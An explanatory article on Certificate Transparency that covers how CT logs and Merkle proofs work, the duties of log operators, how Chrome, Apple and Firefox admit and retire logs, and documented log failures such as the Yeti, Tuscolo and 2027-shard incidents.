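# Certificate Transparency log operators: failures, disqualifications and concentration

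## What does a Certificate Transparency log operator promise?

Certificate Transparency (CT) is a system that publicly records the certificates web browsers use to check whose site they have reached. Independent organisations called log operators each keep one or more CT logs, which are append-only lists of certificates. Browsers such as Chrome, Safari and Firefox refuse a certificate that comes without signed receipts from these logs.

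The certificates come from certificate authorities (CAs). A site owner generates a pair of cryptographic keys, keeps the private one and sends the public one to a CA. The CA checks that the applicant controls the domain, for instance by asking them to put a random value in its DNS records, and then signs a certificate that binds the domain name to the public key. A browser accepts the certificate if its signatures lead back to a root certificate that the browser's maker trusts. Browsers trust several hundred CAs, and any of them can vouch for any domain, which Laurie (2014) complained about in *Certificate Transparency*. Even a site that chooses its own CA carefully therefore depends on all the others being well run.

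In 2011 that CA was DigiNotar, a Dutch company. An intruder entered its network on 17 June, reached the CA servers on 1 July and issued the first rogue certificate on 10 July. One of the certificates covered Google's subdomains, and an attacker used it for weeks to intercept the traffic of people in Iran. DigiNotar noticed the breach on 19 July, but the public learned of the Google certificate only on 28 August. Fox-IT investigated the breach, and its final report, *Black Tulip* (2012), lists 531 rogue certificates and counts 298,140 affected IP addresses, 95% of them in Iran. The list is incomplete, and nobody could complete it, because DigiNotar kept its log files on the CA servers, where the intruder had full administrative rights. Fox-IT found that someone had tampered with the files, so the absence of suspicious entries could not rule out further rogue certificates.

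The obvious remedy was a record outside the CA's control. Adam Langley and Ben Laurie, both engineers at Google, had a plan by November. Langley's blog post *Certificate Transparency* (ImperialViolet, 2011) quotes Laurie's ten-second summary, in which certificates go in a public audit log, servers present proof of registration along with the certificate, browsers check the proof, and domain owners watch the logs. Together with a third Google engineer, they specified the protocol in *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013), usually cited as RFC 6962. Certificate Transparency's own timeline, *Our Story*, dates Google's first log to March 2013 and the first log from another company, the CA DigiCert, to September 2013. Chrome has required logging for all certificates issued after 30 April 2018, and Apple for those issued after 15 October 2018.

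### The path of one certificate

Suppose the owner of example.com asks a CA for a certificate at noon on Monday. The CA checks that the owner controls the domain. The finished certificate has to carry receipts from logs, but a log can give a receipt only for something it has already received. The CA therefore signs a precertificate to send to the logs first. It has the same contents as the coming certificate plus a "poison" extension, a field that makes every ordinary browser reject it. Under RFC 6962, the CA's signature on the precertificate is binding, so wrongly issuing a precertificate counts as wrongly issuing the certificate.

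The CA sends the precertificate to several logs, together with the chain of certificates that links it to a root. Each log checks that the chain ends at a root on its list of accepted roots. This check keeps out spam, and the stored chain prevents the CA from denying responsibility later. The log does not check whether the CA should have issued the certificate.

The log then immediately returns a signed certificate timestamp (SCT). The SCT contains the log's identity, the time and a signature that covers the certificate's contents. It is the operator's promise to include the certificate in the log within a fixed period, the maximum merge delay (MMD). According to the Certificate Transparency project, the MMD is usually 24 hours, a length chosen to give operators time to repair a fault before browsers exclude them.

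By a minute past noon the CA may have all the SCTs it needs. It removes the poison extension, embeds the SCTs, then signs and delivers the certificate. When somebody visits example.com, the browser receives the SCTs inside the certificate, verifies each signature with the log's public key, which it already holds, and counts the valid SCTs. Google Chrome's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires SCTs from two logs for a certificate with a lifetime of up to 180 days and from three logs for a longer-lived one, in both cases from at least two different operators. Only logs on Chrome's log list count. Firefox uses the same numbers, according to *Updated Mozilla CT Log Policy* (Wilson, 2025).

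The browser never contacts the log during this process. Langley ruled out such lookups in his notes for a talk, *Certificate Transparency* (ImperialViolet, 2012), because they slow down every connection and too many networks block them. So at five past noon on Monday, a browser will accept the new certificate for example.com based on two signatures, even though the certificate may not yet be in any log. By noon on Tuesday, each log should add the entry and sign a new summary of its contents, after which anyone can read the entry.

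### Four certificates in a Merkle tree

A log could publish a plain list, but then anyone who wanted to check it would have to download all of it, again and again. RFC 6962 uses a Merkle tree instead. The building block is a hash function, H (here SHA-256), which turns any data into a fingerprint of 32 bytes. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same fingerprint. With four certificates, C1 to C4, the tree looks like this:

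```
          root
         /    \
        g      h
       / \    / \
      a   b  c   d
      |   |  |   |
     C1  C2  C3  C4
```

Each hash in the bottom row comes from one certificate: a = H(0x00 ‖ C1), and likewise for b, c and d, where ‖ means "followed by". Each higher hash comes from the two below it: g = H(0x01 ‖ a ‖ b), h = H(0x01 ‖ c ‖ d), and root = H(0x01 ‖ g ‖ h). The leading bytes 0x00 and 0x01 stop anyone from passing off an inner node as a certificate. If a single character of C2 changes, so do b, g and the root.

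An inclusion proof shows that a given certificate is in the tree with a given root. For C4, the proof consists of c and g. The checker computes d from the certificate, h from c and d, and the root from g and h, then compares the result with the root that the log has signed. Using two hashes in place of the other three certificates saves little here, but the proof grows only with the logarithm of the number of entries, so a log of a billion entries needs about thirty hashes.

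A consistency proof shows that a later tree contains everything in an earlier one, unchanged and in the same order. When the log held only C1 to C3, its root was H(0x01 ‖ g ‖ c). The proof that the four-certificate tree extends it consists of c, d and g. The checker recomputes the old root from g and c, computes h from c and d, and then computes the new root from g and h. If both roots match, the operator has added C4 and changed nothing else. When the log grows from four certificates to seven, the old root becomes the left half of the new tree, so the proof needs only one hash, for the right half.

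These proofs bind the operator only because the log signs its roots. A signed tree head (STH) contains the size of the tree, a timestamp and the root hash, under the log's signature. If the operator quietly deletes C2 and rebuilds the tree, nobody can construct a consistency proof between the old root and the new one, and anyone who kept the old STH holds two signed statements that cannot both describe one append-only log. The STHs conflict in the same way if the operator shows the owner of example.com a tree without the rogue certificate and shows a victim's browser a tree with it. Laurie and colleagues treated such a pair of STHs as cryptographic proof of misbehaviour.

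The proof requires somebody to obtain both STHs. In 2013 the designers described logs as "untrusted", meaning that nobody had to trust them, since everybody could check them. A draft of the successor standard, IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), instead says that its auditing mechanisms make it necessary to treat each log as a trusted third party.

### The operator's undertakings

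RFC 6962 and the browser makers' rules for logs together give an operator five duties:

- include every certificate for which the log has issued an SCT, within the MMD;
- never alter or remove an entry;
- show everyone the same log;
- keep the log reachable, for submissions and for downloads;
- keep the signing key out of other hands.

For the first duty, Apple allows an MMD of at most 24 hours for logs that follow RFC 6962, and one minute for logs that use static-ct-api, a newer interface. The duty applies only once the operator has issued an SCT. An operator may reject a submission, for example because the certificate has expired, but Google Chrome's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy* forbids issuing an SCT for a rejected submission.

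Log operators are allowed some downtime but no correctness failures. Apple asks for 99% uptime by its own measurements, which would let a log be offline for about seven hours in a 30-day month and remain in good standing. *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025) gives Chrome's expectations as 99% availability and 100% correctness. It counts keeping to the MMD as part of correctness, so even one certificate in a billion that misses its deadline is a violation. RFC 6962 also bars operators from imposing conditions on anyone who wants to retrieve or share the data.

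Browsers recognise a log only by its key, so a thief with the key could sign SCTs for certificates that the operator never sees, and browsers would accept them. RFC 6962 has no procedure for replacing a log's key, so an operator who needs a new key must start a new log.

Most operators now start new logs regularly anyway, to limit the size of each one. A log grows as long as it accepts certificates, so Google Chrome admits new logs only as shards. A shard accepts only certificates that expire within a set period, such as from 1 January 2027 up to but not including 1 July 2027. Each shard is a separate log with its own key, tree and STHs, and the operator must fulfil the five duties for each one. Once the period has passed, every certificate in the shard has expired and browsers no longer need its SCTs.

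### Monitors

CT prevents nothing unless someone reads the logs. Monitors do this, following a simple routine that Laurie and colleagues set out. A monitor fetches the latest STH, checks its signature, downloads all the entries, rebuilds the tree and compares its root with the signed one. When a new STH appears, the monitor downloads the new entries and checks that they account for the new root.

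A monitor can search a log's entries for certificates that a domain owner did not order, and it can also catch the log misbehaving. As an example of the first use, the Certificate Transparency project cites Facebook, which announced in 2016 that CT had helped it detect a breach of its internal certificate rules.

Anyone may run a monitor, but few domain owners will want to. Dahlberg and Pulls (2017), in *Verifiable Light-Weight Monitoring for Certificate Transparency Logs*, pointed out that a monitor must run continuously and download the logs in full, and that a market in monitoring services has grown up as a result. These services email a customer when a new certificate for its domain appears. If no email comes, the customer has to trust that no new certificate exists, even though Certificate Transparency was designed to reduce the need for trust.

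### When is a certificate "in" the log?

The most important duty, inclusion within the MMD, has no settled meaning. RFC 6962 requires the log to incorporate a certificate into its tree within the MMD and, separately, to produce on demand an STH no older than the MMD. Its security section also describes the MMD as the longest time anyone can use a wrongly issued certificate before it is available for audit, a limit an operator can break while obeying the other two rules.

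Kat Joyce, who worked on CT at Google, showed how in *Maximum Merge Delay* (2018), a post to the mailing list where Chrome's team discusses its CT policy. Joyce described RFC 6962 as not entirely consistent on the point and constructed a case. In terms of the example above, a log issues an SCT at noon on Monday. At 11:59 on Tuesday it signs an STH that includes the certificate, but does not publish it until 11:58 on Wednesday. The certificate entered the tree within 24 hours, and the STH was less than 24 hours old when the public saw it. Yet the certificate stayed hidden for almost 48 hours, nearly twice the 24 hours that the MMD is supposed to allow an attacker.

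The question arose from a failure of DigiCert's Yeti log, which had published STHs covering every entry on time, although monitors had trouble downloading the entries themselves for a while. Jeremy Rowley of DigiCert reported that download requests had jumped from about 10 an hour to 600,000, and that some monitors had seen the log as down for more than 24 hours while others had not. He asked which of these monitors the log needed to be up for. *Yeti nterruption post-mortem* (2018), DigiCert's own account, gives separate figures for the delay in merging and the delay in publishing.

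The participants disagreed about how to classify such a case. Ryan Hurst wanted to keep the MMD as a measure of the log's internal state and measure availability separately, although he agreed that a 48-hour gap was unacceptable. Joyce answered that outsiders cannot see a log's internal state, so the STH must at least be public within the MMD. Alex Cohn thought this requirement was still too weak, because a malicious log could include a certificate, publish a valid STH and inclusion proof, and then return an error to anyone who asked for the entry. It could also serve the entry to the browser makers' monitors and withhold it from everyone else. Joyce replied that Google downloads all entries from logs and republishes them, which would prevent this, but she conceded that its tool had not yet started on Yeti.

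Andrew Ayer, the founder of the monitoring company SSLMate, argued that a certificate reaches a monitor equally late whether the log includes it late or includes it on time but cannot serve it. He would have counted both cases as downtime against the 99% uptime requirement, and would have treated an STH that appears after the deadline as an MMD violation, whatever its timestamp.

The distinction matters because an operator may have hours of allowance left for an outage but has none for a breach of the MMD. Ayer's proposal is attractive because it classifies failures by the harm they cause, but it would also have moved some of them from the strict MMD standard to the more lenient one for outages. The thread produced no rule, and Joyce observed that Chrome judged incidents case by case. The ambiguity has persisted. In *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs*, DeBlasio (2025)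 still separated inclusion from the ability of outsiders to observe it. He explained the one-minute MMD for the newer logs as a way to make clear that entries should be retrievable in close to real time.

### A promise made before the deed

All of these problems come from the decision to have browsers accept a log's promise to publish a certificate instead of proof that the certificate has been logged. Laurie and his colleagues first wanted to put an inclusion proof in each certificate. But a log that must stay reachable runs on several machines in different places, and those machines have to agree on the order of entries before they can produce a proof. That is usually quick, but Laurie recounted that it could take hours or even days during an outage, and the CAs would not make their customers wait that long. A log can sign an SCT, which is only a promise, in under a millisecond. Langley's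 2012 notes on ImperialViolet acknowledged that the old worry, that a CA might not publish a certificate, had given way to a new one: "what if the log promises to publish something, but doesn't?"

An operator can therefore break the promise even if it signed the SCT in good faith. Suppose the log signs an SCT for example.com at noon on Monday and loses the disk holding the submission an hour later. The signature remains valid, so browsers go on accepting the certificate, but no monitor will ever find it in that log. The domain owner cannot distinguish this from an operator deliberately hiding the certificate. Laurie concluded that a log must not lose a certificate once it has issued the SCT, so it should probably store each submission in several data centres before signing.

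Certificates need SCTs from more than one log, which limits the damage if one log fails. If one operator loses a submission, monitors should still find the certificate in another operator's log. An attacker who wants to hide a certificate has to control the CA and every log whose SCT the certificate carries.

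## How do browsers choose which logs to trust, and what happens when they stop?

Browser makers decide which logs their browsers recognise, and an attacker who wants to hide a certificate needs logs that are recognised. Each browser carries a log list, a file with the name, operator, public key and state of each log. Google compiles one list for Chrome, and Apple compiles another for its devices. Firefox takes its logs from Google's list, so an operator that wants its SCTs to work in Chrome, Firefox and on Apple devices has to satisfy both Google and Apple.

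### Getting a log into Chrome

A new operator first files an issue in the public tracker of Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. Under Chrome's log policy, the operator thereby declares that it is independent of all existing log operators, and it must tell the Chrome team if this changes. The declaration matters because a certificate needs SCTs from two operators, and Chrome treats operators as distinct if they have separate entries in its log list. Two companies that hid a common owner could supply both SCTs and defeat the purpose of the rule.

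Google monitors new logs before it admits them. It checks that they follow their interface specification, are available, are append-only, and look the same from every vantage point. Operators also add a Google test root to their accepted roots so that Google can submit its own certificates and time how long they take to appear. These tests continue for the lifetime of each log.

Since the dispute over DigiCert's Yeti log, Chrome has changed how it measures the 99% availability it requires. It used to request only each log's latest signed tree head (STH), so a log could have perfect measured uptime while nobody could download its entries. In *Announcing new availability monitoring and requirements for logs trusted by Chrome*, Ibarra Lopez (2023) told operators that Chrome would measure nearly every type of request separately and expect 99% on each. The rule took effect on 31 March 2024. In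 the follow-up thread, *New availability requirements for logs trusted by Chrome*, he said Chrome planned to send about one request every three minutes for most types. Failed downloads now count as downtime, as Ayer had wanted in 2018.

A log is useful to a CA only if it accepts the CA's root. Chrome expects logs to accept submissions from all CAs that Chrome trusts by default, and an operator who wants a shorter list must explain why in the application. In October 2025, in a thread that Ben Wilson of Mozilla had started about Firefox's policy, operators disagreed about whether they had to add new roots after admission. Filippo Valsorda, who helps run the Tuscolo logs, wrote that his team adds new roots to existing shards. Pim van Pelt, who runs the logs of IPng Networks, wrote that his logs kept their original roots because one of his two log programs needs an intrusive restart to change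 them. Ryan Dickson answered for Chrome that operators must keep adding new roots to every log that is still taking certificates or applying to do so.

Even if an operator meets all these requirements, Google decides at its sole discretion whether to include the log and may remove it "at any time, and for any reason".

### From Pending to Rejected

Google gives every log one of six states:

| State | Meaning | Do SCTs embedded in certificates count? |
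|---|---|---|
| Pending | The operator has applied and Google is monitoring the log | No |
| Qualified | Up-to-date copies of Chrome recognise the log; older copies may not | Yes |
| Usable | Every copy of Chrome that enforces CT recognises the log | Yes |
| ReadOnly | The operator has stopped accepting certificates but keeps the log online | Yes |
| Retired | Google has withdrawn recognition from a stated moment onwards | Only with restrictions |
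| Rejected | The application failed, or all certificates in the log have expired | No |

Chrome treats Qualified, Usable and ReadOnly logs alike when it checks a certificate. The difference between Qualified and Usable is a signal to CAs. When Google qualifies a log, it sends out a new log list, but a copy of Chrome that last updated six weeks ago does not have that list and would reject a certificate that depends on the new log. To limit this problem, Chrome stops enforcing CT altogether once it has gone 70 days without a new list. So 70 days after a log becomes Qualified, every copy of Chrome either has the log on its list or no longer requires SCTs, and CAs can safely use the log. The drawback is that a browser cut off from updates for 70 days accepts certificates that were never logged.

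The monitoring beforehand normally takes 30 days, according to Ayer's *Certificate Authorities Are Once Again Issuing Certificates That Don't Work* (2025). A new shard therefore needs about 100 days before CAs can rely on it. Before April 2019, Google allowed for a much longer wait of roughly 31 weeks.

An operator who wants to stop taking certificates can ask for the ReadOnly state. Google then publishes the log's final size, so monitors can tell if it grows after that.

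Retirement usually follows a failure. Google cannot distinguish deliberate violations from accidental ones, so it treats both as equally severe. Operators may switch off a Retired log, and Google encourages them to delete its key.

A log that reaches the end of its planned term normally goes straight from Usable or ReadOnly to Rejected, which in this case does not imply any fault. When Joe DeBlasio of the Chrome team announced the removal of seven shards for the first half of 2025, he told site owners that they did not need to do anything. Google records the keys of Rejected logs so that no operator can apply with one again.

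### A certificate with two SCTs

Google Chrome counts the SCTs embedded in a certificate each time it validates the certificate. The certificate needs two or three SCTs from at least two operators. SCTs from Retired logs still count towards this requirement, but at least one SCT must come from a log that is Qualified, Usable or ReadOnly at the time of the check.

Suppose example.com has a 90-day certificate, issued on 2 March and valid until 31 May, with one SCT from log A and one from log B. The logs have different operators, and both are Usable. On 1 April Google retires log A. The certificate keeps working because its SCT from log A predates the retirement and its SCT from log B meets Chrome's requirement for one from a current log. If the CA doesn't notice the retirement and issues another certificate on 2 April with SCTs from the same two logs, Chrome rejects it because only the SCT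 from log B counts.

On 1 May Google retires log B as well. The first certificate has two SCTs from two operators, both issued before Google retired the logs, but Chrome now rejects it because neither log is current. The certificate has 30 days left, and neither the CA nor the owner of example.com has done anything wrong, but the owner needs a new one. Chrome would still accept the old certificate if it also had an SCT from log C, which the rules did not require.

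Chrome uses the timestamp signed by the log to decide whether an SCT predates the log's retirement. If Google retires a log because someone stole its key, the thief can backdate a new SCT. Chrome's requirement for an SCT from a log still in good standing limits the damage, because monitors should find the certificate in that log.

Some servers send SCTs separately from the certificate during the connection. Both SCTs must then come from current logs, and the site would have failed on 1 April. But the server's owner can fetch new SCTs without replacing the certificate, which is why Google can be stricter in this case.

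If one of its logs is retired, a certificate with two SCTs depends on the other log alone. When the Chrome team retired DigiCert's Yeti 2025 log, it suggested in *Retiring Digicert Yeti 2025 log in Chrome* that CAs might reissue the affected certificates as a precaution, though its policy did not require this. More certificates will soon have only two SCTs. The maximum lifetime fell from 398 to 200 days on 15 March 2026 and will fall to 100 days a year later, according to Postbox Services' *TLS certificate lifetimes*. Chrome requires a third SCT only for certificates that last more than 180 days, so no new certificate will then need one. Shorter lifetimes, however, also leave less time for a second log to fail before the certificate expires.

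### Apple, Firefox and other browsers

The main differences between the three log programmes concern procedure:

| | Chrome | Apple | Firefox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log list | Google's | Apple's | Based on Google's |
| Application | Public issue tracker | Email to Apple | Through Google |
| Required availability | 99% on each type of request | 99%, as measured by Apple | "Reliable", with no figure |
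| Wait between Qualified and Usable | 70 days | At least 74 days | Follows Google's list |
| Enforcement ends without updates after | 70 days | 60 days | 70 days |

Apple uses the same six log states as Google and likewise reserves the right to retire any log at its discretion. It requires logs to trust all the roots in Apple's root store, so an operator must cover the root stores of all three browser makers. The 60-day limit on enforcement does not appear in Apple's log programme, but Bailey Basile of Apple disclosed it in reply to Tong (2026), in *Question Regarding CT Log List Validity in Apple’s CT Policy*.

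Apple's rule, like Chrome's, forces a CA to use at least two log operators. According to *Apple's Next CT Policy Update* (Wilson, 2021), a certificate valid for up to 180 days needs two SCTs from different operators. A longer-lived certificate needs three, with at most two counted from any one operator. Apple also requires at least one embedded SCT from a log that it currently approves, so the certificate in the example would fail on an iPhone too if Apple retired the same two logs.

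Apple introduced its version of the rule in April 2021, but Chrome kept an older one, which required one SCT from a Google log, until it adopted matching requirements in April 2022. Hardenize (2021), a company that tests websites' security, found CAs still issuing certificates under the old rule after Apple's change. Some had apparently read "180 days" as six calendar months, which can be a few days longer, and so included one SCT too few. GlobalSign's *Certificates non-compliant with Apple Certificate Transparency Policy* (2021) records failed connections as a result.

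Firefox began enforcing CT much later, in version 135 on desktop and version 145 on Android, according to MDN, Mozilla's documentation site for developers. Mozilla told site owners in *Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox on desktop platforms* that sites that work in Chrome and Safari should also work in Firefox. Mozilla has no application process of its own for logs, but it reserves the right to assess or disqualify any log independently.

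Mozilla's *SecurityEngineering/Certificate Transparency* explains that Mozilla compiles the log list into Firefox, so most users get a new list by updating the browser. Firefox originally kept enforcing CT for 12 weeks without an update, as Matthew McPherrin noticed in October 2024 in the thread *Certificate Transparency enforcement in Firefox*. Chrome's limit was 10 weeks, so an 11-week-old copy of Firefox could have rejected certificates that relied on a log Google had already declared Usable. Mozilla has since shortened Firefox's limit to 10 weeks.

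Microsoft's Edge also uses Chrome's list, according to Ayer. Android has its own CT policy for apps but takes its log states from Chrome. For all these products, a team at Google or a team at Apple normally decides whether to recognise or drop a log.

### The certificates for 2027

In late 2025 the two lists disagreed, and many CAs did not notice. Certificates could then last up to 398 days, so from the end of November 2025 CAs could issue certificates that expired in 2027. They needed logs for the first half of 2027 (2027h1 shards) to be Usable by then. *Call for 2027 Log Shards* (DeBlasio, 2025) had asked operators to apply by 1 August, which would leave about 20 days to spare after the usual 100-day wait.

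Google's own shards, Argon2027h1 and Xenon2027h1, missed the date. Ayer reported that someone on the Chrome team had set a 70-day timer for the monitoring period instead of a 30-day one, so the shards would become Usable in Chrome on 27 December instead of 17 November. They were already Usable on Apple's list.

By contrast, DigiCert's shards, Sphinx2027h1 and Wyvern2027h1, were Usable in Chrome by 10 December but absent from Apple's list. DigiCert had been slow to apply. In mid-August, DeBlasio was still asking in the thread *DigiCert 2027 logs* whether DigiCert meant to submit them to Chrome, and it applied to Apple only on 3 September. Basile, who was tired of having to write "URGENT: The Internet is about to break" every year, explained that Apple could manage only a few list updates a year. Apple wanted applications by January or July so that it could deploy new lists in February and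 August, and now could not deploy another until January 2026 at the earliest.

A few weeks earlier, on 7 November, Rob Stradling of Sectigo, a CA that also runs logs, had pointed out that the only 2027 shards Usable at Apple were Sectigo's own. Since a certificate needs logs from two operators, the only certificates expiring in 2027 that could have satisfied Apple were those expiring before 20 January. Two other operators had some 2026 shards that ran into the new year, one of them until that date. Basile replied that more shards would become Usable before the end of November, and these added six operators.

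So there were enough logs, and a CA only needed to choose shards that were Usable on both lists. Ayer found sixteen CAs that had not done so. A post by Arabella Barks about a certificate from the CA Certum had made him suspicious, and he searched SSLMate's database, a 51-terabyte copy of the logs' contents. *Attention CAs* (Ayer, 2025) first listed ten CAs on 2 December, but Ayer had to remove TrustAsia because of a bug in his query. By 10 December he had found others, and only five of the sixteen had fixed their systems. The other eleven had all issued broken certificates in the previous two days.

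Whether such a certificate worked depended on the visitor's device. Apple devices refused certificates that relied on Wyvern2027h1. An up-to-date copy of Chrome accepted those that relied on Argon2027h1, but a copy with a log list from early October did not. The CA IdenTrust enabled Argon2027h1 at 17:40 on 2 December, and a customer reported an error page twenty minutes later. IdenTrust removed the log within 70 minutes of enabling it and counted 49 affected certificates, 46 of them its own internal ones (IdenTrust, 2025).

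IdenTrust published an incident report, but Ayer doubted that the causes at most of the other CAs would ever come out. A CA that breaks one of the rules for issuing certificates must explain itself publicly and may lose the browsers' trust. CT was not one of those rules, so a CA could issue unlogged certificates to customers who wanted privacy, although browsers would reject them. Chrome has since tightened its rules and now requires CAs to submit every precertificate for a web server to at least one log that is Qualified or Usable in Chrome, according to Encryption Consulting's *What Certificate Transparency Is and Why It Matters*. That requirement alone would not have prevented the failures of 2025, because Argon2027h1 was Qualified and the DigiCert shards were missing only from Apple's list.

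### Apps that copied Chrome's list

Some app developers wanted CT to protect their apps' own connections, so they used software libraries that download Chrome's log list and reject certificates without suitable SCTs. Google forbids this use of the list without its explicit permission, because an app that cannot keep up with changes to the list stops working. Google's *Upcoming changes for applications using Chrome’s CT Log Lists* mentions several cases of severe breakage after necessary updates. When Google tried to withdraw version 2 of the list, so many apps broke that it kept the file online.

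These apps made it riskier for Google to change the list that protects Chrome's own users. In *Upcoming changes for 3p applications relying on Chrome's CT Log Lists*, DeBlasio (2026) announced in January that Google would separate the apps' list from Chrome's. Google now tries to recognise the apps by their requests and sends them a frozen list that gets no new logs. The frozen copy of version 3, the current format, went live in April 2026. The apps will run out of logs as the shards on the frozen lists reach the end of their terms. Certificates expiring on or after 1 January 2027 will not be able to get SCTs from real logs on the version 2 list, and for version 3 the date is 1 July 2027.

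To keep old apps working, Google followed a suggestion from Stradling and added two "mimics" to the frozen lists. Each mimic looks like a log but is only a key pair, and Google published the private keys. Anyone can sign an SCT with them, so a developer can always obtain two SCTs that the app will accept. An attacker can do the same, so the app's SCT check no longer shows that anyone has logged the certificate. Google warns that apps using the frozen lists no longer gain any security from CT.

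Google could not contact all the developers, so it planned to break their apps briefly as a warning. Between 1 July and 1 November 2026 it would cut the frozen lists down to the two mimics for up to four hours at a time, at most once every two weeks. An app would keep working during these periods only if its server already sent SCTs from the mimics. DigiCert warned its customers that permanent failures would follow as their existing certificates expired.

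In *Freezing log lists and adding mimic logs Requirements*, the developer 方 (2026) asked Google in June to leave three logs out of the planned breakages, saying that millions of people still used old versions of the app. DeBlasio refused because Google could not check such claims. He added that two of the three log identifiers in the request were malformed, and that Venafi, which the developer had named as one log's operator, had no logs on the list.

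Apple once faced a similar problem when some of the logs its own devices relied on were due to close. Basile (2019), in *Continued Operation of Logs with Planned Turn Down Dates*, explained that important Apple services on these devices, which ran iOS 11 and other software of that generation, needed certificates with SCTs from qualified logs.

### The end of Tuscolo2025h2

A browser can still list a log as usable after its operator has taken it offline, even if the log has never failed. Tuscolo2025h2 held certificates that expired in the second half of 2025, and Google had measured its uptime at 100%. In *Sunsetting Tuscolo2025h2*, Valsorda (2026) announced on 12 January 2026 that his team would stop accepting certificates the next day, archive the log and then take it offline. The log went offline on 19 January. Sixteen minutes after Valsorda reported this, Ayer pointed out that Chrome still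 listed it as Usable.

This mattered because Chrome does not check whether a certificate's expiry date falls within the shard's range. It would still have accepted an SCT from Tuscolo2025h2 in a certificate valid well into 2026. If the log had issued such an SCT, anyone looking for the certificate would have needed the log's entries, which were no longer online. Ayer did not suspect that this had happened, since the final tree contained no unexpired certificates. But a new monitor could confirm this only by downloading the archive over BitTorrent, because the log exceeded the Internet Archive's limit of 1,100 gigabytes. Existing monitors would raise false alarms about the missing log, and people who see many of these may ignore a real one.

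Valsorda restored access to the entries the same day, although he was not convinced. His log had signed no new STHs since it stopped accepting certificates, and a stale STH violates RFC 6962 just as an outage does. He asked why monitors should tolerate one and not the other. Ayer conceded that a stale STH might also set off alarms. His own service ignored stale STHs because a log that answers requests but signs nothing new has most likely stopped growing, while a log that does not answer could be hiding entries from the monitor.

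DeBlasio then explained that the mismatch arose because the Chrome team changed log states by hand and preferred to remove all the expired shards at once. The team waited until at least 20 days into each half-year to do this, because some operators' shards run a few weeks past the date in their names. Until then the logs remained Usable, and their operators had to keep them online and accept valid submissions. DeBlasio apologised for not having told the operators.

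By this standard, Tuscolo2025h2 broke Chrome's policy when it stopped accepting certificates, a week before it went offline. The breach was largely formal, since every certificate in the log's range had expired and the policy allows logs to reject expired certificates. DeBlasio agreed with Valsorda that reopening the log for submissions would be an unnecessary risk.

Other operators adjusted their plans. Van Pelt paused the shutdown of his own 2025 shards. In *Upcoming Let’s Encrypt CT Log Changes*, Let's Encrypt announced the closure of its older 2025 shards after Chrome had listed them as Rejected. DeBlasio said that Chrome would automatically move each shard to Rejected a week after the end of its range. Cloudflare Radar showed Google's Argon2026h1 as Rejected on 9 July 2026, eight days after its range had closed.

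## How does anyone find out that a log has failed?

Google and Apple can act on a broken log only after somebody notices that it is broken. RFC 6962, the CT specification, says that outsiders can efficiently detect misbehaviour, such as issuing an SCT for a certificate and never logging it, and prove it "to the world at large". This is true of some failures, but for others the only evidence is a string of failed downloads or the operator's own admission.

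A log signs only two kinds of statement, signed certificate timestamps (SCTs) and signed tree heads (STHs). When signed statements contradict each other, anyone can check the contradiction without trusting the person who reports it. But a log does not sign its error messages or the batches of entries it sends to monitors, so an operator can dispute a failure that shows up only there.

### What proves each kind of failure

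When a log includes a certificate after the MMD has passed, its own tree contains the evidence, because every entry carries a timestamp that should match the one in the SCT. Ayer (2025) reported such a case in *TrustAsia CT2025A and CT2025B MMD Violations*. An entry in TrustAsia's CT2025A log had a timestamp of 05:02 on 13 July, but an STH that the log signed at 00:58 on 15 July stopped some 3,000 entries short of it. The certificate had by then waited almost 44 hours, and the limit was 24. Once a later STH covers the entry, the operator has signed both the entry's timestamp and the time of the STH that omitted it.

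An unincorporated SCT is harder to prove. An inclusion proof can show that a certificate is in the tree, but no equally short proof can show that one is missing, because the log stores entries in order of arrival. The accuser needs the SCT and a full copy of the log, up to an STH signed after the deadline. If the copy reproduces the signed root but does not contain the certificate, the SCT and the STH together prove the failure. Logs that use static-ct-api include the entry's position in the SCT, so a checker only has to look at that position in the tree.

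Two signed tree heads (STHs) from one log with the same tree size but different root hashes prove that the log has failed. If the sizes differ, the accuser also needs the entries behind both roots to show that the larger tree does not extend the smaller one. To discover that an operator is showing different histories to different viewers, someone has to compare the STHs those viewers received.

A monitor may also download an entry whose hash is inconsistent with the signed root. If the operator still has the correct data, it can serve that instead, and the monitor cannot prove that it ever received the wrong version. If the hash in the tree is wrong, for instance because of a memory error, no data will match it, and anyone who downloads the log can confirm the fault.

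From the outside, lost data looks like an outage. Monitors can record which downloads fail and for how long, but only the operator knows whether the data still exists. Observers can also measure different lengths for the same outage, as they did in the dispute over DigiCert's Yeti log.

A stolen key may leave no evidence. If the thief signs an SCT for an unlogged certificate, outsiders will find what looks like an ordinary unincorporated SCT. Otherwise they depend on the operator to discover the theft and disclose it.

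### Ayer's count

At an industry summit in October 2025, Ayer presented a tally of these failures. Ayer, in *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, counted 23 between 2016 and 2025, of which 16 were fatal, meaning that the log lost its recognition for good. Here are his counts beside the evidence that each kind of failure leaves:

| Failure | Count | Fatal | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
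| Unincorporated SCT | 6 | 6 | Signed |
| MMD violation | 5 | 0 | Signed |
| Multi-day outage | 5 | 3 | Measurement |
| Inconsistent STH | 4 | 4 | Signed |
| Inconsistent entry | 1 | 1 | Signed only if the hash in the tree is wrong |
| Data loss | 1 | 1 | Measurement and the operator's admission |
| Private key compromise | 1 | 1 | Usually the operator's admission |

Every unincorporated SCT was fatal to the log and none of the MMD violations were, although both begin with an SCT for a certificate that is not yet in the log. If the log adds the certificate late, the failure is an MMD violation. In the abstract of his talk, Ayer distinguished recoverable from irrecoverable failures. An operator can clear a backlog or bring a server back, but it cannot take back an STH or log a certificate that it has lost. Still, three of the five long outages ended in withdrawal, so browsers also drop logs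 for failures that an operator could in principle repair.

This is one monitor operator's count, and it includes only failures that somebody noticed. Ayer leaves out short outages. He also seems to count incidents rather than logs. An outage of several weeks in 2023 affected three logs, another in 2025 affected two, and a configuration mistake in 2020 led two logs to sign inconsistent STHs. His breakdown by cause adds up only if each of these incidents counts once. Counting each affected log separately gives at least 27 failures.

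### Google's compliance monitor

The Chrome team checks logs with Monologue, a system Acer described at the same summit. It tests availability, the inclusion of certificates and the consistency of each tree, partly in near real time and partly at longer intervals. Chrome's security engineers take turns handling incidents and aim to respond within 24 hours. The engineer in charge checks whether the fault lies with the log or with the monitoring, and may then contact the operator. The case then goes to the public mailing list. If the team is considering retiring the log, it works out what the removal would break.

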